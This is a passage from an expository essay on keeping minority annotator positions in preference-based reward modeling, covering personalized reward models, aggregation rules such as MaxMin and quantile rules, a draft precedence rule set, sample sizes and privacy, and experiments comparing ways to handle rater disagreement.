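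In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that the learned types can disappear during training. The penalty on z is lowest when every annotator gets the same value. If the reward model can predict most choices from the text alone, training may push it to ignore z, which leaves a single score for everyone. To prevent this, they create an imaginary opposite for each annotator by reversing all of that annotator's choices. They then train the encoder to place the two at mirror-image points, which it can't do if it gives everyone the same z.

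These are the results for a model with 3 billion parameters.

| Made-up users | Ordinary reward model | Variational preference learning | With imaginary opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | 62.25% | 62.37% | 63.28% |
| Four types | 57.07% | 57.03% | 61.56% |

With four types, the original method gave every user the same z and did no better than an ordinary reward model. With two types, it distinguished between users but raised accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Neat clusters of annotators on a chart therefore don't guarantee better predictions. The ordinary model scored 62% on two types here and 50% in the 2024 experiment, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

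*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) sorts annotators into clusters and trains one reward model per cluster, as a compromise between one model per person and a single model for everyone. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a single model can infer a new person's preferences from a few examples.

*MiCRo* (2025) uses a mixture model, which combines several reward functions with weights that depend on the prompt x:

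P(A beats B) = w₁(x)P₁(A beats B) + … + w_K(x)P_K(A beats B).

Each P comes from one reward function, and the weights add up to 1. One type might have a large weight on medical questions and a small one on poetry. The method can learn from ordinary comparisons, so applying it to existing data takes little extra work. But if the data doesn't identify which choices came from the same person, a type may not match any real group of people.

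*PrefMoE* (2026) also uses a mixture, in simulated control tasks. The method's performance barely changed as the number of annotators rose from 10 to 100 and the total number of comparisons stayed the same, while three competing methods got worse. This is encouraging for large annotation projects, but the experiment didn't involve language.

Learned types are hard to use in a governing rule because they come without names. Poddar and colleagues could tell which cluster preferred honesty because they had created the users. With real annotators, a developer might find that 12% of people belong to type 3 without knowing whether type 3 cares about honesty, dislikes long answers or mostly clicks the first option. To find out, the developer should read the pairs where type 3 differs most from the others and ask its members for their reasons. A correct description should let a reader predict how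 those members will vote on new pairs. A type that nobody can describe this way shouldn't have its own rule.

### Naming by reason

A label such as "cost comes first" is easier to apply to a new case than a demographic group or a cluster number, provided it describes why people voted as they did. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might look for reasons in existing votes. The paper studies annotators' discretion, meaning their freedom to decide which answer is better.

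The team took 21 principles from an earlier project, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For each pair of answers, they asked GPT-4o which answer each principle favored, if any. When at least one principle favored an answer and none favored the other, the team called it a consensus. When principles favored different answers, the annotator's choice showed which principle the annotator had put first.

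From these conflicts, they estimated a weight for each principle with the Bradley–Terry formula, treating principles as the competitors in place of answers.

In the harmlessness part of the public Anthropic dataset and in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of pairs. In the Anthropic data, annotators gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and the least to helpfulness, obedience and protecting free speech. When the principles agreed, annotators chose against them 28.9% of the time in the Anthropic data and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF.

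Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but the annotator may have had a good reason that wasn't among the 21 principles, or GPT-4o may have misjudged which answer a principle favored. In the Anthropic data, two other language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also went against the consensus in 15.6% and 9.3% of the cases where they had a preference. GPT-4o did so in only 0.65%, as expected, since its own judgments had defined the consensus.

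GPT-4o supplied the reasons afterwards, which is the more serious problem for a dissent record. An annotator who simply liked the shorter answer would appear to side with whichever principle favored it. The analysis also treats all the annotators in a dataset as one person. If half always put free speech first and half always put it last, the method would give free speech a moderate weight that matches neither group.

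A record of a minority position should use reasons that annotators write themselves, ideally when they vote. These reasons can be rationalizations, but the developer can test them. For example, an annotator who says they preferred answer B because it mentioned a deadline should no longer prefer it when the deadline is removed. A language model can help sort thousands of reasons under a few labels, as long as annotators can confirm that the labels fit.

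Even when a recorded reason is accurate, the finished AI system may not reflect it. The reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained ranked 14% to 21% of pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human annotators. Chatbots trained with those reward models reversed 44% to 71% of pairs, slightly more than before that training. A random ranking would reverse about half.

Labeling positions by the reasons for them seems the best default. The developer can still count how many people in each group hold a position, and can use learned types to find positions that nobody thought to look for. But when annotators can't explain a shared preference, or when the question is what a particular community finds offensive, a group label may be the most accurate.

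### Datasets that keep individual judgments

None of these methods can recover individual views from averages. HelpSteer2 originally provided only average scores, but Xu and colleagues report that a later update added the individual ones. They want other datasets to publish individual scores too.

A developer also needs a code for each annotator that stays the same across cases, though it doesn't have to reveal anyone's name.

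Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey. The developer should decide whom the annotators are supposed to represent, recruit enough people from each relevant group, and use background information to correct imbalances. For example, if a group makes up 20% of users but only 5% of annotators, each vote from that group can count four times as much in an overall estimate. They also suggest recording ties, so that annotators who see no difference between two answers don't have to invent a preference.

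PRISM, the dataset in which some annotators rated the same material inconsistently, has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, according to Chua and colleagues. That is an average of 20 people per country, which is too few to say much about disagreement within most countries.

### How many people a position needs

If n randomly chosen members of a group vote on a pair, and a share p of them prefer one answer, the 95% margin of error is roughly

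1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 30 judgments from 30 people and an even split, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/30) = 0.18, or 18 percentage points either way. If 60% of them prefer answer B, the true share in the group could plausibly be from 42% to 78%, so the developer couldn't say with confidence that most of the group prefers B.

The table's last column shows how many annotators a developer would have to recruit at random to expect that many from a group that makes up 5% of the population.

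| People from the group | Margin of error at an even split | Total recruits for a 5% group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 points | 200 |
| 30 | 18 points | 600 |
| 100 | 10 points | 2,000 |
| 400 | 5 points | 8,000 |

Recruiting directly from the group avoids most of this expense. Giving extra weight to the few members already in the pool doesn't, because it adds no information about the rest of the group.

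Asking the same people about more cases helps less than one might expect. Suppose n people each judge m related pairs, and the correlation between two judgments by the same person is ρ. For estimating the group's overall support for a position, their judgments are worth about

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If 30 people judge ten pairs each and ρ is 0.5, their 300 judgments are worth about 55, and the margin falls from 18 points to 13. Thousands more pairs from the same people would leave it at about 13, because the remaining uncertainty is about whether these 30 people are typical.

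Combining characteristics quickly makes groups small. Gordon and colleagues' test data had 11,262 annotators, but only 54 were Hispanic conservative men. With five annotators per comment, only about one comment in 40 would have been rated by any of them. Their interface does not fill seats from groups that are too small. They also had to drop an average of 4% of the seats moderators requested, because the dataset didn't contain enough people with the requested combination of characteristics.

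Jury learning makes up for sparse data by using judgments from similar annotators. This usually improves predictions, but it can shift an unusual annotator's predicted views toward everyone else's. The record should include the number of real judgments from the group alongside any prediction.

### Privacy and cost

The most useful information about annotators is often the most sensitive. Gordon and colleagues give the example of sexual orientation, which may matter for judging an insult but many people keep private. Removing names doesn't solve the problem, because an outsider could still identify annotators by matching the remaining details with another dataset. If the 54 Hispanic conservative men were spread evenly over six age bands and five levels of education, there would be fewer than two in each combination.

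Gordon and colleagues suggest warning annotators about this risk and exploring differential privacy, which adds random noise so that published results reveal little about any one person. But the noise distorts the results for small groups the most, which are often the groups whose positions a developer is trying to preserve.

Labels based on reasons require less personal information, since "cost comes first" can be a useful label even if nobody knows the annotators' incomes. But the reasons can identify people, as when someone mentions their hometown or an illness. Learned types don't require demographic questions, though a long list of someone's choices may still reveal their politics or religion.

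A developer can reduce these risks by keeping identities in a separate file, paraphrasing revealing explanations and not reporting on very small groups. Chua and colleagues kept registration details apart from the data they analyzed, told participants how they would use the answers, and let them skip prompts or withdraw.

Recording minority positions mostly takes people's time. If 30 members of a small group each judged 200 disputed pairs at one minute per judgment, the work would take 100 hours. Writing a reason might add a minute per judgment, bringing the total to 200 hours, and repeating a quarter of the pairs with reasons would bring it to 250. By comparison, Kim and Kim trained their smaller model in under 14 hours on a graphics processor, and adding the imaginary opposites increased that time by less than 2%.

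The developer can save money by collecting a few quick votes on every pair, then asking new annotators for reasons only where the first ones disagreed. Even then, full records make the most sense for positions that a governing rule will use from the first training run.

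## Writing rules for which position governs

To apply rules about which position governs, a developer trains a reward function for each position, sorts prompts into categories, and combines the positions' scores according to each category's rule. Different rules can favor different answers even when nobody disputes the scores.

### One answer for everyone

Suppose 60% of annotators hold one position, 30% a second and 10% a third. Each position scores three possible answers out of 10.

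| Answer | 60% position | 30% position | 10% position | Weighted mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 2 | 4 | 5.2 | 2 |
| Y | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.6 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 8 | 9 | 5.7 | 4 |

If the majority position governs, X wins. This rule is easy to explain, and it doesn't require anyone to judge how strongly people feel. But an ordinary reward model trained on everyone's comparisons would also rank X first, because X wins 60% of its comparisons on average, Y 50% and Z 40%. A developer who always follows the majority therefore gains little from storing the other positions, apart from knowing whom the majority outvoted.

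Z wins narrowly under the weighted mean. The argument for this rule is that strong feelings should count for more than weak ones, as in the example of low-income students and the Pell Grant. But 60% of people get the answer they like least.

A third rule is to reward the answer with the highest minimum score, which is Y. Y is nobody's favorite, but it scores at least 5 under every position. This rule makes sense when the developer can give only one answer and wants to avoid treating anyone badly.

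A low quantile is a softer version of the worst-off rule. The developer gives each answer the highest score that at least, say, 80% of people's scores reach, which is 2 for X, 5 for Y and 4 for Z. The two rules differ when only a small group objects. If the three positions scored an answer 8, 8 and 1, it would get 1 under the worst-off rule but 8 under this one, because the objectors make up only 10% of people. A low quantile suits questions where a bad answer could do harm, and using the low end of the spread made distributional reward models safer against jailbreaks.

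Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a family of rules that runs from the mean to the worst-off rule. If n people give an answer positive scores s₁ to sₙ, its overall score is

w = [(s₁^(1−α) + … + sₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)),

where α sets how much the rule penalizes inequality. At α = 0 this is the ordinary mean, at α = 1 the formula gives way to the geometric mean, and as α grows further w approaches the lowest score. With ten people divided as in the example, Z wins at α = 0, but Y wins once α reaches 0.3. Even a mild dislike of inequality changes the result.

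### Scores that may not be comparable

The weighted mean and the worst-off rule work only if a 7 from one position means the same as a 7 from another. Pairwise comparisons can't establish that, because they show only the gaps between one position's scores. Adding 10 to the scores of both smaller positions leaves those gaps unchanged, but the majority is then always the worst off, so the worst-off rule favors X. Subtracting 10 from the 30% position's scores instead makes the rule favor Z.

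Adding a constant to one group's scores doesn't change the order under the weighted mean, but changing their units can. Multiplying the majority's scores by 1.1 puts Y ahead of Z, by 5.96 to 5.94. In a Bradley–Terry model, the units depend on how consistently people choose, so a group that always makes the same choice gets wide gaps between its scores even if its members hardly care about the result.

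The developer could rescale each position's scores so that its favorite answer gets 1 and its least favorite gets 0. The weighted mean is then highest for X (0.60), followed by Y (0.57) and Z (0.40). But this assumes that every position has the same amount at stake, which was false in the Pell Grant case. Adding one terrible answer to the list would also change the rescaled scores.

It is safer to ask annotators whether each answer is acceptable, as the researchers did in the Malaysian study. Sorensen and colleagues mention the similar option of counting how many people's scores reach a threshold. If a score of 5 or more means "acceptable", Y is acceptable to everyone, X to 60% and Z to 40%. Annotators still need a similar idea of what "acceptable" means, but they don't need to use the rest of the scale in the same way.

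### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the worst-off rule to the training of the AI system. They look for the system π that maximizes

min over groups u of Fᵤ(π) − β × (drift from the starting model),

where Fᵤ is the average reward that group u's reward function gives the system's answers, and β sets the penalty for drift. In each round of training, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the system in that group's favor.

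If the developer doesn't know the groups, the method starts with several reward functions and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each function on the choices of the annotators assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

Fᵤ is an average over all prompts, so a group's high scores on poetry can offset its low scores on medical questions. A developer who wants to protect a position on a particular topic has to apply the rule to that topic separately. The system can also vary its answers, which sometimes helps the worst-off group. In the example, giving Y 80% of the time and Z 20% yields average scores of 5.6, 5.6 and 5.8, so the lowest score rises from 5 to 5.6.

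Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how far a system trained on a single reward falls short of what would suit a given group. The bound is proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how much more distinctive its preferences are than any other group's. Shrinking a group from 50% to 10% of the population raises 1 − η from 0.5 to 0.9, but shrinking it to 1% raises it only to 0.99. For small groups, the bound therefore depends mostly on how distinctive their preferences are.

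In experiments, GPT-4 played annotators from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times larger, the model predicted 72% of its choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance.

The team then trained chatbots on three such pairs of groups. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained chatbot's answer over the starting model's. In each cell, the first figure is for the group that was the majority in the 10:1 data.

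| Pair | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10:1 | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% | 57.5% / 60.0% |
| 2 | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% |
| 3 | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

The first column is the fairer comparison, because the MaxMin chatbots appear to have learned from equal groups. In that column, the second group gains 2 to 8 points. Elsewhere in the table, MaxMin seems to help the minority by 10 to 15 points without hurting the majority. The test used 50 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points.

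In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The single-reward system wrote long positive reviews, while MaxMin wrote short positive ones. That is an improvement, but an easy one, because a review can be both short and positive. The worst-off rule is most controversial when helping one group hurts another.

### Different answers for different people

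The other candidate rules don't select a single winning position. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism in AI systems, and each corresponds to at least one of these rules.

Under distributional pluralism, a system gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. In the example, it would sample each position's favorite in proportion to its support, giving X 60% of the time and Z 40%. Y would never appear, because it is nobody's first choice. Every position gets its share over many conversations, but a user from the 30% position would still usually get the answer they score 2.

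Standard training works against this kind of pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared language models' answers to opinion surveys with the answers of people in the US, Japan and Germany. In every comparison, the models were further from the human distribution after alignment training. For the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2 and the US public, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with better training, sampling would reproduce harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and it would be a poor fit for customer support, where a company needs predictable answers.

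**Letting users choose** avoids the gamble. Sorensen and colleagues call a system steerable if it can faithfully adopt a requested perspective. If everyone in the example gets their favorite answer, the average score is 7.5, compared with 5.7 for the best single answer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists personalized reward models, including Poddar and colleagues' method, among the ways to do this. When an answer affects only the person who asked, there seems to be little reason for anyone else's position to govern. But many users never state a preference, and many answers affect other people.

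Someone other than the user can also decide which position governs, by writing a rule. The rule can assign a topic to a named position, as when "cost comes first" governs questions about paying for college, or let the local position govern in a particular country or organization. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) studies how well language models adopt the decision policies of different organizations. In one domain, models reached similarly accurate decisions even though some followed the organization's decision process much more closely than others. A developer who selects positions by organization should therefore check how the system reaches its answers, because a system that answers familiar cases correctly may still get new ones wrong.

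Overton pluralism means showing all the reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of opinions the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. One earlier system combined several models, each representing a community, and used another model to summarize their outputs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to present several perspectives.

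Combining several positions in one answer works best for questions that deserve a long answer. It can also create false balance by giving a fringe view as much space as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each position has, though they note that language models struggle to do so. The developer can't work out the reward for a combined answer from the scores for the separate answers, because annotators haven't judged the combination.

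### How published rules settle conflicts

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, separates fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the system behind this, called the chain of command. Each instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the one with the higher level prevails. A hard safety rule therefore overrides a user's request for help with a bomb. But the model can usually comply when a user asks it to insult them for fun, because the policy against abuse is a default with less authority than the request.

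Some defaults are also easier to change than others. The system can adjust its tone to suit the context, but it should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only when the user explicitly asks. OpenAI reasons that an explicit request keeps the change visible.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and organized it around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the system's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He criticizes many of the new examples for having answers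 too obvious to teach anyone what to do in hard cases.

These rules settle conflicts between people who give the system instructions. They don't settle whose view should shape a default when the public disagrees about it, which is closer to the problem of disagreement among annotators. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) began to address this question by having about 1,000 people from 19 countries rank four answers to each of several prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

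OpenAI used the study to propose changes that reflected preferences the participants shared. It left their disagreements to future research, though it suggested that later work might define several defaults for different value systems. For now, a participant in the minority can instruct the system differently as a user but cannot make their position govern a default.

Anthropic's constitution is a list of principles for its Claude models. In the early version that Buyl and colleagues discuss, the model in training drew one of the unranked principles at random each time it revised an answer or compared two answers. When two principles conflict, this resembles sampling in proportion to support, except that a principle's influence depends on how often it appears in the list, so stating the same idea in three ways would triple its weight.

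### A draft rule set

The illustrative rules below borrow OpenAI's idea of an order of precedence but apply it to annotators' positions. The percentages are guesses that a developer would need to replace. In each case, the first rule that fits applies.

1. Answers that would help someone commit serious violence, cruelty or crime earn no reward, whoever prefers them.
2. If evidence can settle the question, the answer it supports wins, whatever the vote. If the evidence is incomplete, the system should earn its reward by describing the uncertainty.
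3. If the answer mainly affects the user, the user's stated preference governs. If they haven't stated one and it matters, the best answer asks them or offers a choice.
4. If the question is what the public should do or value, the best answer presents every position held by at least 10% of a representative panel, in terms that its holders would accept, and indicates how much support each has.
5. In all other cases, the majority position governs, with two exceptions. On listed topics, a named position governs because its holders bear most of the consequences. And if more than 25% of annotators call the majority's preferred answer unacceptable, the answer that most people find acceptable wins. That limit drops to 10% if a bad answer could injure someone.

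The 25% limit in rule 5 is a simpler form of a low quantile. An answer must meet one shared threshold for at least three quarters of annotators, so the developer doesn't need to compare scores above or below that threshold. In the example, the majority prefers X, but 40% of people score it below 5. If those people call X unacceptable, Y wins.

Here is how the draft would handle some earlier cases.

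| Case | Rule | Rewarded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet | 1 | States that there are none |
| The correct dose of a medicine | 2 | Gives the dose the evidence supports |
| When Malaysia became independent | 2 | Explains both dates |
| Advice after a breakup | 3 | Is as gentle or blunt as the user asked |
| Whether Malaysia should keep privileges for Bumiputera | 4 | Presents the main positions |
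| How to pay for college | 5 | Covers grants and deadlines, because "cost comes first" governs |

Rule 2 comes before rule 3 because users can choose how a system tells them about a dose, but their preferences don't change which dose is safe. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) supports treating factual questions separately. It sorts annotation tasks into three kinds: those with an observable answer, such as counting how often a name appears; those that guidelines can define but that still produce reasonable disagreement; and those that depend on people's own beliefs and experiences. Disagreement on the first kind probably means somebody made a mistake.

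The invented record from the college assistant shows where the draft is weak. The user asked how to spend a month preparing to apply, and 38 of 150 annotators preferred the answer that mentioned financial aid. One person might sort this under paying for college, where "cost comes first" governs, while another might treat it as a general question, where the majority governs. The vote also can't trigger the 25% limit, because preferring one answer doesn't mean that the other is unacceptable. Annotators would have to say separately whether each answer is acceptable.

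More detailed definitions won't always solve the sorting problem. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who defined categories of television violence so precisely that *America's Funniest Home Videos* fell into the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The labels were consistent, but few viewers would have agreed with them. A developer can test a draft by asking people who didn't write it to sort a few hundred prompts. The developer should also publish the prompts they disagree about as examples, which would answer Mowshowitz's complaint.

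Coyne would probably allow more exceptions for the company. He argues that developers have something like property rights over their system's style, because it affects their reputation, and that nobody else needs a vote on whether it sounds excited or neutral. The draft can allow for this by letting the company set the default tone when users haven't chosen one.

### Reopening cases and letting dissents lapse

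Buyl and colleagues point out that legal precedents develop gradually, which leaves time for correction, while an AI system can repeat a new judgment across millions of conversations at once. Scheduling reviews around retraining therefore makes sense, so that mistakes can be caught before the next version repeats them.

These illustrative rules would cover review.

- **What reopens a case.** Reviewers reconsider a settled case if someone confirms a factual claim in a stored dissent, if a new panel's vote differs from the old one by at least 10 percentage points, or if the system gains an ability that changes the consequences of the answer. They start with the narrowest majorities, since courts overturn those most often.
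- **Who decides.** The reviewers include people who didn't write the original rule and at least one person who holds the dissenting position. They publish their reasons. Only senior management can change the limits in rule 1, and it has to do so publicly.
- **When a dissent lapses.** If two new panels in a row find less than 5% support for a position, or if three years pass without anyone consulting its record, the developer deletes the personal details and written reasons. The vote count and a one-line description remain.

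If a ten-point shift is enough to reopen a case, cases judged by panels of 30 would often be reopened by chance. Even with two panels of 200 people, the margin of error on the difference between them is about ten points when opinion is evenly divided.

OpenAI's process has some of these features. Anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final version. Changes can come from public feedback, problems found in testing, new safety policies or products. In the public-input study, proposals to change higher-authority rules were less likely to succeed. Reviewers also considered dangers that participants couldn't see when judging one conversation at a time, such as large-scale political persuasion. Such dangers are a good reason not to let a new vote change a rule automatically.

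The reasons for the lapse rule are that courts rarely use old dissents and that keeping written reasons creates privacy risks. However, if a position already governs some cases, its record should last as long as the rule that depends on it.

### Objections to the draft

Written rules leave value judgments to whoever writes the rules. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) argues that "alignment" is vague enough for almost everyone to support, and that deciding which values a system should follow means deciding whose values count. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, notes that an earlier version of the spec placed all the other rules inside the chain of command, so whoever controlled the top level could change them. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents its own choices as the public's.

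All of this applies to the draft, where somebody has to decide what counts as cruelty or as a public question. But merging requires the same kind of judgment, such as whether to pool votes or take the majority on each pair, and people are less likely to notice it. With written rules, critics can at least find the decision and the people responsible. A representative panel could write rules 4 and 5, though somebody would still have to decide how to choose the panel.

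**A pure worst-off rule would give small groups a veto.** Suppose 1% of people hold a fourth position that scores X at 9, Y at 0 and Z at 3. The lowest scores for X, Y and Z become 2, 0 and 3, so the rule picks Z instead of Y, even though the other 99% all score Y at 5 or more. The draft avoids this by requiring more than 25% of annotators to reject an answer, or more than 10% where someone could get hurt. Those limits leave very small groups unprotected unless their position is on the list of named positions in rule 5. A group of 1% can get onto that list by showing that it bears the consequences, as people with a rare disease could for questions about treating it.

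People who know the rule may also misreport their views to gain influence. In the example, the majority could make X win by scoring it 8 instead of 7, which would raise its weighted mean to 5.8. Under the worst-off rule, people holding the 30% position could get Z by lowering their score for Y from 5 to 3. Asking only whether answers are acceptable reduces the problem. If people holding the two smaller positions falsely rejected Y, they still couldn't get Z, because only 40% accept it. But the majority could get X by falsely rejecting Y.

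Sampling positions in proportion to their support removes the incentive to lie, since naming another position only makes your favorite less likely to appear. That advantage rarely outweighs the method's other drawbacks. Paid annotators have little reason to lie if they don't know how the developer will use their judgments. The risk is greater in public consultations, where organized groups may take part to change the result. There, the developer should recruit participants at random instead of accepting volunteers.

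A system that follows users' preferences could leave them hearing only their own side. The draft limits this by separating personal questions from public ones. A user can choose blunt advice about a breakup, but a user who asks whether a tax is fair will see the main positions whatever their politics. The boundary is hardest to draw when someone asks for help with a one-sided speech. Rule 3 should cover that request, because the user has chosen the task and knows the result will be partial. Personalization based on memory is riskier, since users may not realize the system has inferred their views. OpenAI's requirement of an explicit instruction before the system departs from objectivity would be a sensible addition to rule 4.

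In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking can meet four reasonable conditions together: it accepts any set of rankings, respects unanimous preferences, orders any two options based only on how people rank those two, and doesn't let one person always decide. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any method that uses rankings to choose one winner from three or more possible winners either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes lets someone benefit by misreporting their preferences.

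These theorems show that no method is perfect in every case, but many cases are simpler. With only two options, such as answering or refusing, majority rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions. If the answers lie along a line from gentle to blunt, and everyone prefers answers closer to their own ideal, choosing the median person's ideal gives nobody a reason to lie. The theorems are also about rankings, which don't show whether a person finds an answer acceptable.

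That extra information helps only if annotators judge each answer on its own. If they see a terrible answer next to a mediocre one, they may call the mediocre one acceptable by comparison, and the result will again depend on a third option. Developers can reduce this risk by showing annotators one answer at a time.

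## Testing a model that keeps dissent against one that averages

Labeled positions and written rules are worth their expense only if a system that uses them serves people better than one that merges the positions. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare ways of handling disagreement on the same data. Many study classifiers that flag offensive posts, which face the same problem as reward models but are easier to test. None of the experiments below combines labeled positions with written rules, so a developer would have to test that combination.

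### Five ways to treat the same ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed comparison involving chatbots. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers to prompts about gender on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. An uncensored chatbot wrote the answers, sometimes after an instruction, for example to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy. The study collected 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three raters per answer. For a given quality, 85% of the answers received differing scores from their raters.

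The team turned the toxicity ratings into five training sets and used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each set. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. Two human experts checked 50 of its judgments and agreed with 85% of them. The table shows the average change in toxicity score compared with the same models without this training. The label counts are calculated from the size of the dataset.

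| Treatment of the ratings | Labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | about 260 | −0.039 |

In Ali and colleagues' main result, keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. But averaging did almost as well, and they call the two methods comparable. Both methods merge the ratings, because even the full set went into one model with no record of who gave each rating. The results therefore show that some ways of merging lose more than others, but not what happens when a model keeps positions apart.

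Majority vote was also a weak baseline here. Three raters choosing among five options often have no majority, and the team broke ties at random. If the raters chose 2, 3 and 5, majority vote could return any of the three, while the average would round to 3. That probably explains why majority vote did barely better than a single rater.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of better data from the effect of more data. The set with every rating had three times as many labels as the merged sets, which could account for its small lead over averaging. The unanimous set had about a seventh as many labels as the merged sets, so its poor result may have little to do with the value of disagreement.

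Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) control for the number of examples per pass in *Same Target, Different Basins*. They trained an image classifier on 10,000 photos that many people had labeled. Each pass through the data used every photo once, with one person's label, and the next pass used another person's label. Training eventually used all the votes, but each pass had as many examples as it would have under majority vote. Accuracy was 87.1%, against 85.7% with majority labels, a gap not much larger than the variation between training runs. Calibration improved more clearly. The typical gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy was 1.9 percentage points, against 7.0 with majority labels. So the extra votes can improve calibration without adding examples per pass, at least for photos, where most disputes have a right answer.

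Other choices in Ali and colleagues' study mattered as much as the treatment of disagreement. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, but by only 0.198 when the team reduced the scale to yes or no. When the team trained for toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, lowered it by only 0.020.

### When a safety score favors one group

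Ali and colleagues also trained models on one group's ratings at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'.

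A developer who chose annotators by these scores would drop the Black and conservative ones. But GPT-4o-mini gave the scores, and its standard for emotional awareness may be closer to that of White and liberal raters. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving the same answer a higher rating for emotional awareness, so the groups seem to have set different thresholds, and scores from a single judge can't show which threshold is right.

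Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods improved safety rather than compromising it. That fits the comparison between keeping every rating and majority vote, but the results for single groups show that a safety score and inclusion can conflict. Toxicity reduction and emotional awareness also conflicted. Training on toxicity alone lowered toxicity by 0.243, and adding emotional awareness lost about a third of that reduction without clearly improving emotional awareness.

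Raters within each group also disagreed considerably about toxicity. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained on "the women's view" therefore averages over a great deal of disagreement among women.

### Confident mistakes about hateful posts

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts, each labeled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. Of the 950 test-set posts with split votes, 405 (43%) split only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. If disagreements were spread evenly across the three possible pairs of labels, that share would be at most a third.

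The team trained three versions of BERT, a small language model. One learned from majority labels and one from vote shares. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged these outputs to make its prediction. The table shows how often each version matched the majority label. "Boundary posts" are the 405 posts on which annotators split between "hateful" and "offensive".

| Training method | Unanimous posts | Split posts | Boundary posts | Confidence when wrong on boundary posts |
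|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 59.5% | 71.0% |
| Vote shares | 80.2% | 57.7% | 60.5% | 64.8% |
| One output per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 55.3% | 49.5% |

The version trained on majority labels was the most confident in its mistakes about boundary posts. Such mistakes matter in moderation because a confident system will remove a post without human review. They also matter for reward models, since a confident score affects training more than an uncertain one.

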